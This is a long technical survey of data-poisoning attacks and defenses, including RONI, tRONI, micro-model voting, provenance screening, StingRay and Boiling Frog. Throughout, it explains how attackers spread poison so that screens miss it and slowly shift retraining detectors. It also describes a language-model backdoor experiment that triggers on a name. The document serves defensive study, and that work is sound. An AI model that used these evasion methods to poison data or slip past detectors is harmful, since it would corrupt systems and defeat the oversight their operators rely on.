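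6. After going through the whole training set in random order, the defender repeats steps 3 to 5 with the next, stricter threshold.

For example, with 20 subsets and a threshold of 0.5, the defense rejects a point if adding it makes more than ten of the 20 models misclassify the target. Every model classified the target correctly before the point was added, so a misclassification afterward is evidence against the point.

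This removes the problem of the small region, because the test consists of the one input the attacker cares about. The defender needs only one correct label, not a clean validation set. But someone has to notice the wrong prediction first, so the attack has already worked at least once. With email, this may happen quickly, when the rival phones to ask about the bid and the recipient finds it in the spam folder. A company that relies on a malware detector may not learn which file got through until much later, if at all. For a backdoor, one known input with the trigger could be enough to trace the poison behind every other use of the trigger.

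Even with the right target, tRONI detects only points that change the target's classification by themselves, and in tests it undid only a minority of the attacks. It can also flag harmless data, because a legitimate training example that resembles the target but belongs to the other class pushes the model in the same direction as a poisoned one. Targets near the boundary between classes are a particular problem. Their classification tends to change from one training run to the next, so a harmless point may appear to cause the mistake. Xu and colleagues also found such inputs easiest to attack.

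### Looking for the target

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) used unusual influence to infer the target when nobody had reported a wrong prediction. An influence estimate normally measures a training point's effect on the whole validation set, but it can instead measure the effect on a single input, to find which training points account for the model's answer. An answer planted by an attacker should depend heavily on a small group of training examples, whereas an ordinary answer should depend a little on many. The defender therefore looks for inputs whose influence scores contain a few extreme values.

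For this check, the defender needs the trained model, all of its training data, and the inputs as they arrive, since an attack leaves no sign until its target appears. The defender also needs scores for ordinary inputs, to judge what is unusual, but does not need to know the target, its correct label or the trigger. A screen with a fixed validation set computes influence once or twice, whereas this check must compute it for every input the defender wants to protect.

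Whether poisoned points show extreme values depends on how their effect is estimated. Removing a single point from the full training set may change nothing, as in the backdoor experiment of *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. An estimate of that effect would then be close to zero for every poisoned point. TracIn, which adds up a point's effect over the course of training, does not have this weakness.

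Predictions that no attacker has influenced can also look poisoned. The same paper notes that predictions on rare inputs typically depend on only a few training examples. The first Finnish email to reach an English-speaking office, or a photograph of an unusual dog breed, could therefore show the same pattern as a poisoned input.

A person could then inspect the few training points behind each suspicious answer, which takes far less time than checking the whole training set. Ten spam emails full of one company's product names would be easy to recognize, as would a set of pictures with the same yellow square. The images in Xu and colleagues' experiments would be much harder to recognize because they have correct labels and no visible changes, so the reviewer would have to rely almost entirely on the influence scores.

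## How attackers keep each point's effect below the threshold

A poison aimed at one email passes the screen because the validation set contains nothing like that email. Adding the email to the set would close this gap, but an attacker could still evade the screen by spreading the harm over many points, so that none does enough damage alone to cross the rejection threshold.

### What a limit on each point guarantees

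Suppose the defender rejects any candidate that lowers validation accuracy by more than τ, and k poisoned points stay within this limit. If their effects add up, then

total loss ≤ k × τ

If the threshold τ is one percentage point, ten poisoned examples can lower the model's accuracy by at most ten percentage points. This bound is weak because the attacker chooses k, the number of poisoned examples. If an attacker sends 100 of the 10,000 messages in an inbox, a defender who wants to lose at most five percentage points in total needs a threshold of 0.05 points, or one more misclassified message in 2,000. Some ordinary emails lower accuracy by much more than that, so the screen would reject them too.

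Even this weak bound depends on the effects adding up. If the points join the base set one after another, the total change is the sum of the steps:

A(B ∪ {z₁, …, z_k}) − A(B) = Σ [A(B ∪ {z₁, …, z_i}) − A(B ∪ {z₁, …, z_(i−1)})]

Each term on the right is the effect of adding a point when the earlier ones are already present. RONI measures every point's effect against the base set alone, A(B ∪ {z_i}) − A(B). In Nelson's procedure, the base sets come from the initial inbox and stay fixed, so no model trains on two candidates at once.

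A defender can restore the bound by moving each accepted candidate into the base set before testing the next one. This takes no additional training runs, because the model trained with an accepted candidate becomes the baseline for the next. But as the base set grows, each new point has less effect on the model, so the defender loses the magnification that made small base sets useful. The attacker can also still cause up to τ of damage with every point.

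### Two points that flip a vote

The additive bound does not hold for a three-nearest-neighbor classifier, which finds the three training emails most similar to a new email and gives it their majority label. Suppose the target is a legitimate email in the defender's validation set, and its three nearest neighbors are all labelled as ham. The attacker then plants emails labelled as spam that are even more similar to the target.

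| Poisoned emails in the training set | Ham votes | Spam votes | Target's label | If one more joins | If one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Ham | No change | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Ham | Turns to spam | No change |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Spam | No change | Turns to ham |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Spam | No change | No change |

When a defender adds one poisoned email to a clean base set, the target email is still classified as ham. Each poisoned email therefore has a marginal impact of exactly zero, so even the strictest threshold that keeps harmless points will accept it. Two of them together flip the target's label. Once three are in the training set, removing any one leaves two, which still flip the label, so a defender who tests emails by removing them one at a time also finds no effect.

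Honest data points can also have zero leave-one-out effect. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes training sets made up of groups of interchangeable points, in which a single point is enough for the model to handle its group correctly. When every group has at least two points, every point's leave-one-out effect is zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows this with a small neural network trained on a few clusters. Removing a point moved the boundary between the classes only if that point formed a cluster by itself.

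Ghorbani and Zou's Data Shapley, which averages a point's effect over many subsets, gives each poisoned email a negative value here. If the honest emails are always present and the three poisoned ones are added in random order, the label flips when the second poisoned email is added. Each poisoned email is second in a third of the orders, so each receives a value of −1/3, and together they account for the whole error. But the attacker can shrink these values by adding more poisoned emails than needed. With 30 poisoned emails when two are enough to flip the label, each one's value is only −1/30.

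Testing pairs of candidates would catch the attack on a three-neighbor vote, but 1,000 candidates form 499,500 pairs. If the classifier used five neighbors, the attacker would need three emails to win the vote, and 1,000 candidates form about 166 million triples.

Poison in the base set can help the defender in this situation, although it makes dictionary emails harder to detect. If ten of 1,000 candidates are poisoned and the defender draws base sets of 100 from the same 1,000, about 39% of the sets contain exactly one poisoned email besides the candidate being tested. Adding the candidate to one of these sets flips the target's label. tRONI tests each point on one known misclassified input. It draws subsets from the training data and keeps only those on which the model classifies the target correctly. In this idealized case, about half of its subsets would expose the candidate. With ten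 poisoned points among 50,000, fewer than 2% would.

### Groups whose effects do not add up

In models that fit numerical parameters, effects usually fail to add up by degrees. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) works through the case of linear regression, where the effect of a group can far exceed the sum of its members' effects. Take c identical copies of a training point. The effect of removing all of them, divided by c times the effect of removing one, is

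(1 − h) / (1 − c × h)

The leverage h of one copy is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly that copy influences the model's fit at its own data point. As c × h approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit.

For example, suppose a model estimates the price of a rare product by averaging its training examples. The data contain one honest example valued at 0 and nine planted ones valued at 10, so the estimate is 9. Removing one planted example lowers it to 8.89, a change of 0.11. Nine such changes add up to 1, but removing all nine planted examples together lowers the estimate by 9. An attacker could rarely outnumber honest examples nine to one in a whole data set, but doing so in a small subpopulation is much easier.

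Two points can also pull a model in different directions, so that removing both changes it less than removing one. A defender who deletes the two points with the worst individual scores may then repair less of the damage than if they had deleted only one.

Statisticians have studied such interactions for decades as masking, in which one outlier hides the effect of another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces this work back to 1980, when Belsley and co-authors proposed a stepwise search: remove the most influential point, recompute every score, and repeat. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) separates joint influence, where points have little effect singly but a large effect together, from masked influence, where a point's effect appears only after others are removed. A stepwise search can uncover masked points, but in the vote with three poisoned emails every score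 is zero, so the scores don't show which email to remove first.

Influence estimates can hide the combined harm of the accepted points. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. This follows from the first-order approximation, and the true effects of retraining may not add up the same way. A defender can therefore compute a small total for the accepted points when the real loss is much larger.

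### Poison that needs clean data to work

A point's effect also depends on the honest data around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned examples that had little effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with clean ones. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small network that already recognized handwritten digits. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7. The training data also contained ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

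After this training, the network mistook 9.8% of patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4, unpatched and correctly labelled, raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean pictures of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the quantity of data did not cause the rise. With or without the clean pictures, the network mistook almost every patched 0 to 4 for a 7, so a defender who knew the trigger and tested it on those digits would have noticed the attack.

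Clarke and colleagues told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

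Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave the cause of the behavior ambiguous. The task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, and training finds it easier to connect the behavior with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the behavior rule that out, which leaves the trigger. They express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the behavior that the model picks up is

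L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to connecting the behavior with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and a perfect match (q = 1), L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76%.

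The formula suggests that a screen could miss this poison in two ways. A defender who tests the suspicious data as a separate batch leaves out the clean examples the poison needs to work. RONI includes clean examples but adds only one poisoned point, and L is below 0.1% when n_p = 1 and there are 100,000 clean examples. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the behavior. The evidence comes from two small language models and a digit classifier, so the effect may differ in large models or in pretraining.

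### StingRay: testing the poison before sending it

StingRay, the attack in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, uses the defender's own test to choose poisoned points. The attacker wants the classifier to mislabel one chosen input, such as a malicious app, but does not control the training labels, so the poisoned points start as genuine examples that already carry the label the attacker wants. The attacker gives each point a few of the target's features, too few for that point alone to change the target's classification. Different points get different features, and together they teach the classifier to associate the target's features with the wrong label.

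Before using a point, the attacker estimates its harm with their own model and data, and discards the point if the harm exceeds a limit. The paper describes this harm as a rise in the classifier's loss, which is close to what RONI measures, and as a change in the classifier's prediction for the target, which is what tRONI measures. The attacker also checks that the finished set of points does not lower overall performance too much.

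An attacker who keeps each poisoned point's effect small needs more points, and each one may require a resource such as a fake account or a compromised server. A point that copies more of the target moves the classifier more, but it is also more likely to fail an impact test, stand out as unusual or receive a different label from the one the attacker wants. To see how often labels would hold, the researchers added ten features to each of 11,847 harmless Android apps and submitted them to the scanning service VirusTotal, which still labeled 89% of them harmless.

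The researchers attacked four systems, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of each. They measured performance by accuracy for the image classifier and by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the other three.

| System | Attacks attempted | Most poisoned points allowed | Average number used | Attacks that succeeded | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100 | 64 | 16 | 70% | 97% |
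| Android malware detector | 1,717 | 425 | 77 | 50% | 99% |
| Exploit predictor | 1,932 | 20 | 7 | 6% | 100% |
| Data breach predictor | 2,002 | 50 | 18 | 34% | 98% |

Against the exploit predictor, the attacker could change only the Twitter features, by posting about vulnerabilities already in the data. Most attempts ran out of points before the target's label changed. The figure for data breaches averages two cases, with 5% of attacks succeeding when the attacker could influence few features and 63% when it could influence more.

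The image and malware results match those of another experiment in the paper that deliberately left out the step of dropping harmful points. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, the attack might succeed less often, or need more points, when points over the limit are dropped.

RONI and tRONI did little to reverse the damage:

| System | Attacks RONI undid | Performance after RONI | Attacks tRONI undid | Performance after tRONI |
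|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Too costly to run | – | Too costly to run | – |
| Android malware detector | 0% | 98% | 15% | 98% |
| Exploit predictor | 0% | 97% | 40% | 67% |
| Data breach predictor | Timed out | – | 20% | 96% |

The malware figures cover only the 97 attacks for which RONI finished. If these were a random sample, RONI's zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, but the excluded attacks may differ. RONI's failure is also little evidence about spreading the harm across many points, because each attack targeted a single app.

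tRONI measures harm on the target itself, so its weak results are better evidence that spreading the harm works. It undid 40% of attacks that used an average of seven points, 20% of those that used 18, and 15% of those that used 77. An attack with only seven points has to give each of them more of the work, which makes them easier to find. Three systems are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in other ways. The paper itself attributes the 40% to the small number of points and to the attacker's limited control over the features. It adds that tRONI measured larger effects for the points it caught than the attacker had estimated, and that an attacker could respond by demanding more certainty before keeping a point.

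An attacker's estimates are less accurate when the attacker has less information. In the separate experiment without the limit, when the attacker knew 20% of the malware detector's features, 79% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's own copy of the model but only 3% on the real one. When the attacker knew all the features but had to collect 8,514 apps independently, the rates were 53% and 21%. Not knowing all the features would probably also make the attacker's estimate of each point's harm less accurate, though the paper does not measure that.

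### Lowering the threshold

A defender can respond to weaker poisoned points with a stricter threshold. An appendix to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* tests this on three of the systems, with 13, 21 and 25 targets, and reports detection rates for the malware detector. The researchers grouped the poisoned apps by the attacker's estimate of each app's harm, then ran RONI and tRONI with lower and lower thresholds.

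Both screens missed most of the apps with low estimated harm, though tRONI caught more than RONI. As the threshold fell, the share of poison that RONI caught rose roughly linearly, but so did the number of honest apps it rejected. Some apps that the attacker had expected to pass were caught anyway. The attacker had estimated harm on a sample of the training data, and a sample can understate a point's effect when the defender tests it with other data. An attacker therefore needs a safety margin, which further weakens each point.

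Simple assumptions let us calculate how the burdens on the attacker and the defender grow. Suppose an attack needs 100 points when the defender rejects any point whose negative impact exceeds 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of honest points' impacts. Suppose also that the points' effects add up, that the attacker keeps each point's harm at the same fraction of the threshold, and that honest impacts are normally distributed around zero.

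| Reject if the loss exceeds | Honest points refused | Poisoned points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.13% | 100 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 150 |
| 1σ | 16% | 300 |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 600 |

Moving the threshold from 3σ to 1σ triples the number of poisoned points the attacker needs, but the defender also loses a sixth of the honest data. Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to add poisoned points. Someone posting text on the web may be able to add 200 more with almost no effort, but the increase could stop an attacker who has to hack an organization's servers to alter each record. When StingRay failed against the malware detector, it had usually reached its limit of 425 points, so limiting how much data one contributor can supply would make a strict threshold more effective, though an attacker could get around the limit by pretending to be many contributors.

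### Splitting an indiscriminate attack

Indiscriminate attacks can use the same method. Nelson mentioned splitting the dictionary across shorter emails as a way around limits on message size, but did not test the fragments against RONI.

Based on the SpamBayes formulas, some fragments would probably pass. In the earlier example with 50 ham and 50 spam emails, one full dictionary email changed the classification of a legitimate message with ten informative words from ham to "unsure".

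Now suppose the attacker splits the dictionary into five emails, each containing two of the ten words. Adding one of them leaves the message with eight informative words and a score of 0.07, still below the limit of 0.15 for ham, so the marginal impact is zero. The message stays ham until eight of its ten words are neutral. After the owner has trained on all five emails, every word is neutral and the message is "unsure", just as it was after the full dictionary.

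A less robust email, with only three such words, becomes "unsure" as soon as one of them loses its value, so a fragment would still do some visible harm if the validation set contained many emails like this. The attacker could reduce that harm by cutting the dictionary into smaller pieces. That would mean sending the same total number of words in more emails, and a defender who counts messages from unknown senders might notice.

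In regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a category, a single point rarely affects the model as much as a dictionary email affects a spam filter. According to *Manipulating Machine Learning*, RONI is therefore a poor fit, because it finds only points with a large individual impact. One of the paper's attacks, StatP, draws poisoned points from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, then moves their values to the edges of the allowed range. It needs little information about the model and runs much faster than attacks that optimize each point, but does slightly less damage.

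### Limits on other quantities

Attackers have adapted to other defenses in the same way. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a poison filter for data that combine text and images, describes how attackers generally respond when a defense relies on some sign of poisoning: they add a constraint that suppresses the sign and preserves the harm. For example, some attacks bring clean and poisoned data closer together in a model's internal representations, and others restrict the telltale frequencies in altered images. StingRay applies this idea to marginal impact, and later work also sets limits on the model's performance over a longer period.

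Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied models that keep learning from a stream of new data. Their attacker can see the current state of the model and prepares it over many updates, subject to a limit on validation loss:

loss on V after the preparation ≤ loss on V before it + γ

During preparation, the attacker makes the model unusually sensitive to one particular later batch of data, so that an ordinary update on that batch ruins the model. The tolerance γ is the amount of damage the attacker expects a monitor to overlook during this phase. In the experiments, preparation stopped if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80% for a model that began at about 83%.

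In one experiment on CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 updates prepared by the attacker lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 82.09%. Each update lowered it by an average of 0.0013 percentage points, about an eighth of one image in a test set of 10,000, so no check of single updates could have detected the effect. One update on an unaltered batch of 100 images then reduced accuracy to 27.66%. The attacker in this experiment could alter the model's updates directly, as a dishonest participant in federated learning might. When the attacker could only make small changes to the training images, the final update lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points.

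A screen that tested every batch before training on it would reject the last one, because the loss is enormous. But that batch may be clean, and the screen would already have accepted the 1,000 updates that prepared the damage. Rejecting the batch would also leave the model fragile. A defender would do better to restore a copy of the model saved before the preparation began, if one was kept.

*Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes an attack that does not lower accuracy on ordinary validation data, even when a defender tests all the poisoned points together. The poisoned model has about the same loss on each input as a normally trained model, but the loss curves much more sharply around that input. The model therefore performs normally on unmodified inputs but makes many more errors when deliberate manipulation or ordinary noise changes them slightly. Adding noisy copies of the validation inputs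 to the validation set could let the screen detect the damage, if the poisoned points cause enough of it in the small models that the screen trains.

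## Screening data in batches by time or source

A defender can answer an attacker who spreads harm thinly by testing many points at once. In the subpopulation attack on CIFAR-10, for example, each mislabelled picture did too little harm to measure, but together they cost the classifier almost two points of accuracy. To measure a collective effect like this, the defender adds a whole group G to the base set:

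Δ(G) = A(B ∪ G) − A(B)

Alternatively, the defender can train on all the data, then on everything except G, and compare the two models. One test also replaces hundreds.

Screening in batches works only if the poisoned points fall into the same batch, and the defender doesn't know which points are poisoned. The defender therefore needs to group the data by something the attacker can't easily control, such as when each point arrived or who sent it. Batch screening misses harm that the validation set can't reveal, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

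### One small model for each time slice

An anomaly detector for network traffic learns what a site's normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a packet doesn't fit. Nobody labels the training traffic, so if an attack happens during the training period, the detector learns it as normal and ignores it later. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, relied on the fact that most attacks are brief compared with a long recording. A worm outbreak, for instance, fades once administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. Their method works as follows:

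1. Split the recorded traffic into consecutive slices of a few hours and train a separate small detector, called a micro-model, on each.
2. Let every micro-model label every packet in the training data for the final detector: 0 for normal, 1 for abnormal.
3. Average the labels to get the packet's score. The votes can count equally or in proportion to the number of packets each micro-model trained on.
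4. Train the final detector on the packets whose score is at most a voting threshold V. Use the others to build a separate model of abnormal traffic.

Suppose there are 100 micro-models and V is 0.35. If an attack occurred in only two slices, the models trained on the other 98 flag its packets as abnormal. The packets score 0.98, which is above V, so the defender discards them. An ordinary request scores close to 0 because nearly all the slices contain it.

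The vote is a kind of outlier filter that measures how strange a packet looks to models trained on other periods. Unlike RONI, it needs neither labels nor a validation set, and the defender never compares a model trained with the packet to one trained without it. Poison confined to two slices corrupts only two votes in 100, whereas an outlier filter trained on all the data also learns from the poison it is supposed to find. The vote also discards rare honest traffic. Cretu and colleagues consider this desirable, because content such as the random part of a web cookie gives a detector no useful information about the site.

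They tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers, about four million packets. The first 300 hours trained the micro-models, the next 100 supplied the packets for the final detector, and the last 100 were for testing. Anagram and Payl are existing detectors that examine the byte sequences in packets. Each cell gives the share of attack packets detected, followed by the share of other packets that caused false alarms.

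| Detector | Server www1 | Server www | Server lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, all traffic | 0%, 0.07% | 0%, 0.01% | 0%, 0.04% |
| Anagram, after the vote | 100%, 0.10% | 100%, 0.34% | 100%, 0.10% |
| Payl, all traffic | 0%, 0.84% | 40%, 6.0% | 64%, 64% |
| Payl, after the vote | 77%, 6.6% | 61%, 10% | 87%, 2.4% |

Without the vote, Anagram had learned the attacks as normal and missed all of them. Giving it signatures of known attacks raised detection only to between 17% and 20%. Attacks are much rarer than other traffic, so false alarms can outnumber them even at these low false alarm rates. On www1, a rate of 0.10% across 775,000 packets gives about 775 false alarms, compared with 99 real attack packets. Cretu and colleagues suggest sending every flagged packet to a heavily monitored copy of the server to check whether the packet does any damage.

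The perfect detection rates also somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because the researchers chose the voting threshold that gave the best detection, and the attack packets came from just four attacks on one kind of forum software. In a separate test, they inserted worms such as CodeRed into the traffic, and the detectors recognized all of them.

### Micro-models against StingRay

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* tried the same vote on classifiers with labelled data, as a defense against StingRay, which keeps each poisoned point's effect small. The defender trains one classifier per period and removes the training points that most of them consider suspicious. The results were uneven:

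| System | Attacks undone | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Not tested, no reliable timestamps | – |
| Android malware detector | Rejected all the training data | – |
| Exploit predictor | 0% | 33% |
| Data breach predictor | 55% | 91% |

On the exploit predictor, the vote correctly identified the poisoned points but undid none of the attacks. It also discarded many of the vulnerabilities that had exploits. A predictor that has lost most of its positive examples will probably label an exploitable vulnerability harmless even without poison, which is what the attacker wanted.

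Rare classes may explain much of this. Only about 6% of the vulnerabilities had known exploits, so a training set of roughly 2,500 would contain about 160 positive examples, or 16 in each of ten slices. A classifier trained on so few tends to predict the common class for everything, and the vote then treats genuine positive examples as errors. Malicious apps were similarly rare in the malware data, whereas about 17% of the organizations in the breach data had been breached. The paper itself credits the breach result to time-series features, which suit the method and produced more balanced slices.

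For data breaches, the vote did better than tRONI, which tests points one at a time. tRONI undid only 20% of these attacks, though it kept slightly more of the predictor's performance.

### Testing each source's data

Screening by source again compares models trained with and without the data. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) use provenance, a record of where each data point came from, such as a sensor, a Twitter account, a credit card account or a version of a device's software. They assume that the attacker cannot forge these records and controls only some of the sources.

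If the defender has a trusted set, the procedure is:

1. Divide the untrusted data into groups that share a source.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
3. Measure the accuracy of both on the trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, remove the group permanently. Move on to the next one.

The second version has no trusted set. The defender randomly splits every source's data into a training half and an evaluation half. When testing a source, the defender removes its points from the evaluation half as well, so that an attacker's evaluation points cannot make its training points look harmless.

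In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues generated 200 honest points on a line, where points farther right were more likely to be labelled 1 and the true boundary was at 0. One compromised source added 30 points labelled 0 on the right-hand side. These moved the learned boundary to 2.84, and removing them from the training half brought it back to −0.20. Yet accuracy on the full evaluation half fell from 82% to 78%, because the corrected model's predictions on the planted evaluation points counted as errors. When the source's points were removed from the evaluation half too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the test detected the source.

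Their main experiments covered only the version with a trusted set. The attacker tried to lower the overall accuracy of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin. In the first experiment, two of twelve devices sent only poisoned points. These made up 200 of the 1,000 training points and cut accuracy by about 20% on average. Testing by device gave better accuracy than no defense once the trusted set had at least 120 points, and with 280 points accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on honest data. RONI with Nelson's calibration did poorly even with the largest trusted sets.

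The second experiment used a stronger attack, which optimizes each poisoned point, on images of the handwritten digits 0 and 4. Testing by device helped with 90 trusted points, while RONI needed 120 to help and never performed as well. Both experiments suit group testing unusually well because each device supplied either only honest data or only poisoned data.

The method also needs far fewer trainings than RONI. With twelve devices, the defender trains one model on all the data and one more per device, or 13 in all. For the same 1,000 points, RONI with Baracaldo and colleagues' settings of 50 calibration points and ten repetitions would need 10 × (1 + 50 + 1,000) = 10,510 trainings. The difference in computation is smaller, because RONI's base sets had 20 points each, while the device test trains on nearly all the data every time. If training time is proportional to the number of points,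 testing by device takes about one-sixteenth as long.

### Spreading poison over many slices or sources

Both methods depend on the attacker being confined to a minority of groups. For micro-models, the limit follows from the voting threshold. Poisoned slices vote that the attack is normal, so if a share p of the equally weighted slices contains the attack, its packets score 1 − p. They pass the vote if

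p ≥ 1 − V

With V at 0.35, the attacker must repeat the attack in 65 of 100 slices, or about 195 of the 300 hours. Cretu and colleagues tested an extreme case by inserting one attack's packet into every slice and into the traffic for the final detector. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%.

Repetition works for the attacker only if the content stays recognizably the same. The researchers also put 2,100 samples of attack code into the traffic, 20 in each slice and 100 in the data for the final detector. They used a tool that disguises every copy differently. All the micro-models flagged all 100 samples in the final detector's data, because about 82% of the byte sequences in them were new to the average slice.

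Cretu and colleagues propose that sites share their models of abnormal traffic to counter persistent attacks. When they poisoned one of three servers at a time, its average detection rate fell to between 45% and 52%. Removing everything that matched the other two servers' abnormal models brought detection back to 100%. Deleting the shared byte sequences took under half a minute but roughly doubled the false alarms. Rechecking the training packets individually avoided that increase but took 11 to 33 minutes. The repair works only if some of the partners have rejected the attack themselves, and a dishonest partner could list a site's legitimate traffic as abnormal.

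Sources can also cooperate, a case that Baracaldo and colleagues left for future work. Suppose two compromised sensors send the same poison, and the data from either one is enough to ruin the model. Both pass the test, because leaving out one sensor doesn't stop the other from ruining the model. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest a variant that starts from a model trained on trusted data and adds one source at a time, which would expose both sensors. This variant fails when the damage requires both sensors, since each is harmless alone, but leaving one out would then repair the model and reveal the attack.

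A defender could run both tests with about two trainings per source. Three sensors would still pass both if any two of them were enough to cause the damage, like the three planted emails in the nearest-neighbor vote. But testing pairs is much more practical for sources than for single points, because a hundred sources form only 4,950 pairs.

An attacker may also be able to create new sources easily. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* proposes cryptographic records that protect the integrity of training data. Such a record can prove which account sent a point, but not that the account's owner is honest or that ten accounts belong to ten different people. Grouping by source is therefore more useful for a company's own sensors or for bank accounts than for anonymous web pages.

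### Slow poisoning of a detector that retrains

Time slices have another weakness when the defender updates the model regularly and uses the current version to screen the next batch. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) demonstrates this on a detector of unusual traffic in Abilene, a backbone network linking twelve sites in the United States. The detector measures traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these measurements vary most, and the first four account for most normal variation. The detector removes the part of each new set of measurements that lies along these four directions and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

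The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack that floods a victim with traffic along one route. In the week before, the attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route, mostly when the first link is already busy. This makes traffic on the route vary more, and because PCA chooses its directions by variance, one of them shifts toward the route. When the flood comes, much of it falls along a direction that the detector treats as normal, and the rest stays below the threshold.

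On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. One week of chaff doubled this miss rate when it raised traffic on the route's links by 4%, and a 10% increase in traffic raised the miss rate to 24%.

An attacker with more time can add the chaff gradually. Nelson calls this the Boiling Frog attack. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything that the current model flagged. The attacker starts with a small amount of chaff and multiplies the total by a constant factor κ each week:

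chaff in week t = κ × chaff in week t − 1

Each week's chaff shifts the model, so the model accepts most of the next week's traffic as training data and shifts a little further. Rubinstein and colleagues reported that increasing the volume by 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% a week took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

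Comparing each batch with a fixed early model would remove this weakness, but the detector retrains because normal traffic also changes. Fully automatic updating can make the problem worse by removing the operator who might spot the trend. Cretu and colleagues worked toward such automation in a follow-up, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*.

A simpler detector shows how much the attacker gains when the defender discards old data. Suppose it flags any point farther than R from the average of its training data, and the attacker wants to move that average by a distance D. The attacker sends points just inside the boundary. If the detector keeps all its data, starting with n points, the average becomes harder to move as the data accumulate, and the attacker needs about

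k = n × (e^(D/R) − 1)

points. If each new point instead replaces a typical old one, k is only n × D/R. With n = 1,000 and D = 3R, the attacker needs about 19,000 points in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

Both figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Honest points pull the average back toward its original position. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new data and the detector keeps only recent points, the average settles about R × ν / (1 − ν) from its starting point, as long as the detector keeps accepting the honest points. An attacker with 5% of the data can then move the average by about 0.05R, however long the attack lasts. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for this type of detector against attackers with full and limited control. The Abilene detector lacks this protection because chaff travels on the same links as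 honest traffic, so the attacker can alter any measurement without supplying most of the data.

### A detector that outliers cannot sway

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) changes the training method so that the detector depends less on catching the poison beforehand. PCA is easy to mislead because it looks for the directions with the greatest variance, which depends on squared distances and can be dominated by a few extreme values. Antidote instead looks for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. It also centers the data on a median instead of the mean, and sets its alarm threshold from the median and median absolute deviation of the residuals.

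For example, suppose 100 measurements of a route's traffic include 20 each at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 units from the usual level. If chaff changes ten of the zeros to 20, the variance rises from 2 to 38, but the median absolute deviation rises only from 1 to 1.5. An attacker would need to alter half of the measurements to move the median absolute deviation to any value they like.

Nelson's thesis reports that chaff amounting to 10% of the traffic badly damaged the original detector but only slightly affected Antidote, which did better on nearly every route. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original performed almost as poorly as random guessing. Without poisoning, Antidote was almost as accurate as the original. Antidote also rejected more of the contaminated traffic when retraining, which slows the gradual attack because less chaff carries over from one week to the next.

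### How large a group should be

A large group can hide a few poisoned points among many honest ones. Suppose that honest points' impacts average zero with a standard deviation of σ, that each poisoned point does harm h, and that effects add up. The expected harm of a group of g points, k of them poisoned, is then k × h, and the honest variation is about σ√g when k is small. The harm, measured in standard deviations, is

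k × h / (σ × √g)

A single point tested alone scores h / σ, so the group test is more sensitive only when k is greater than √g. A group of 100 must contain more than 10 poisoned points, and a group of 10,000 more than 100. The table uses h = 0.3σ, a harm that a single test would almost never detect. For simplicity, it assumes the same noise level for wholly poisoned groups.

| Points in the group | All poisoned | Ten poisoned |
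|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | – |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.03 |

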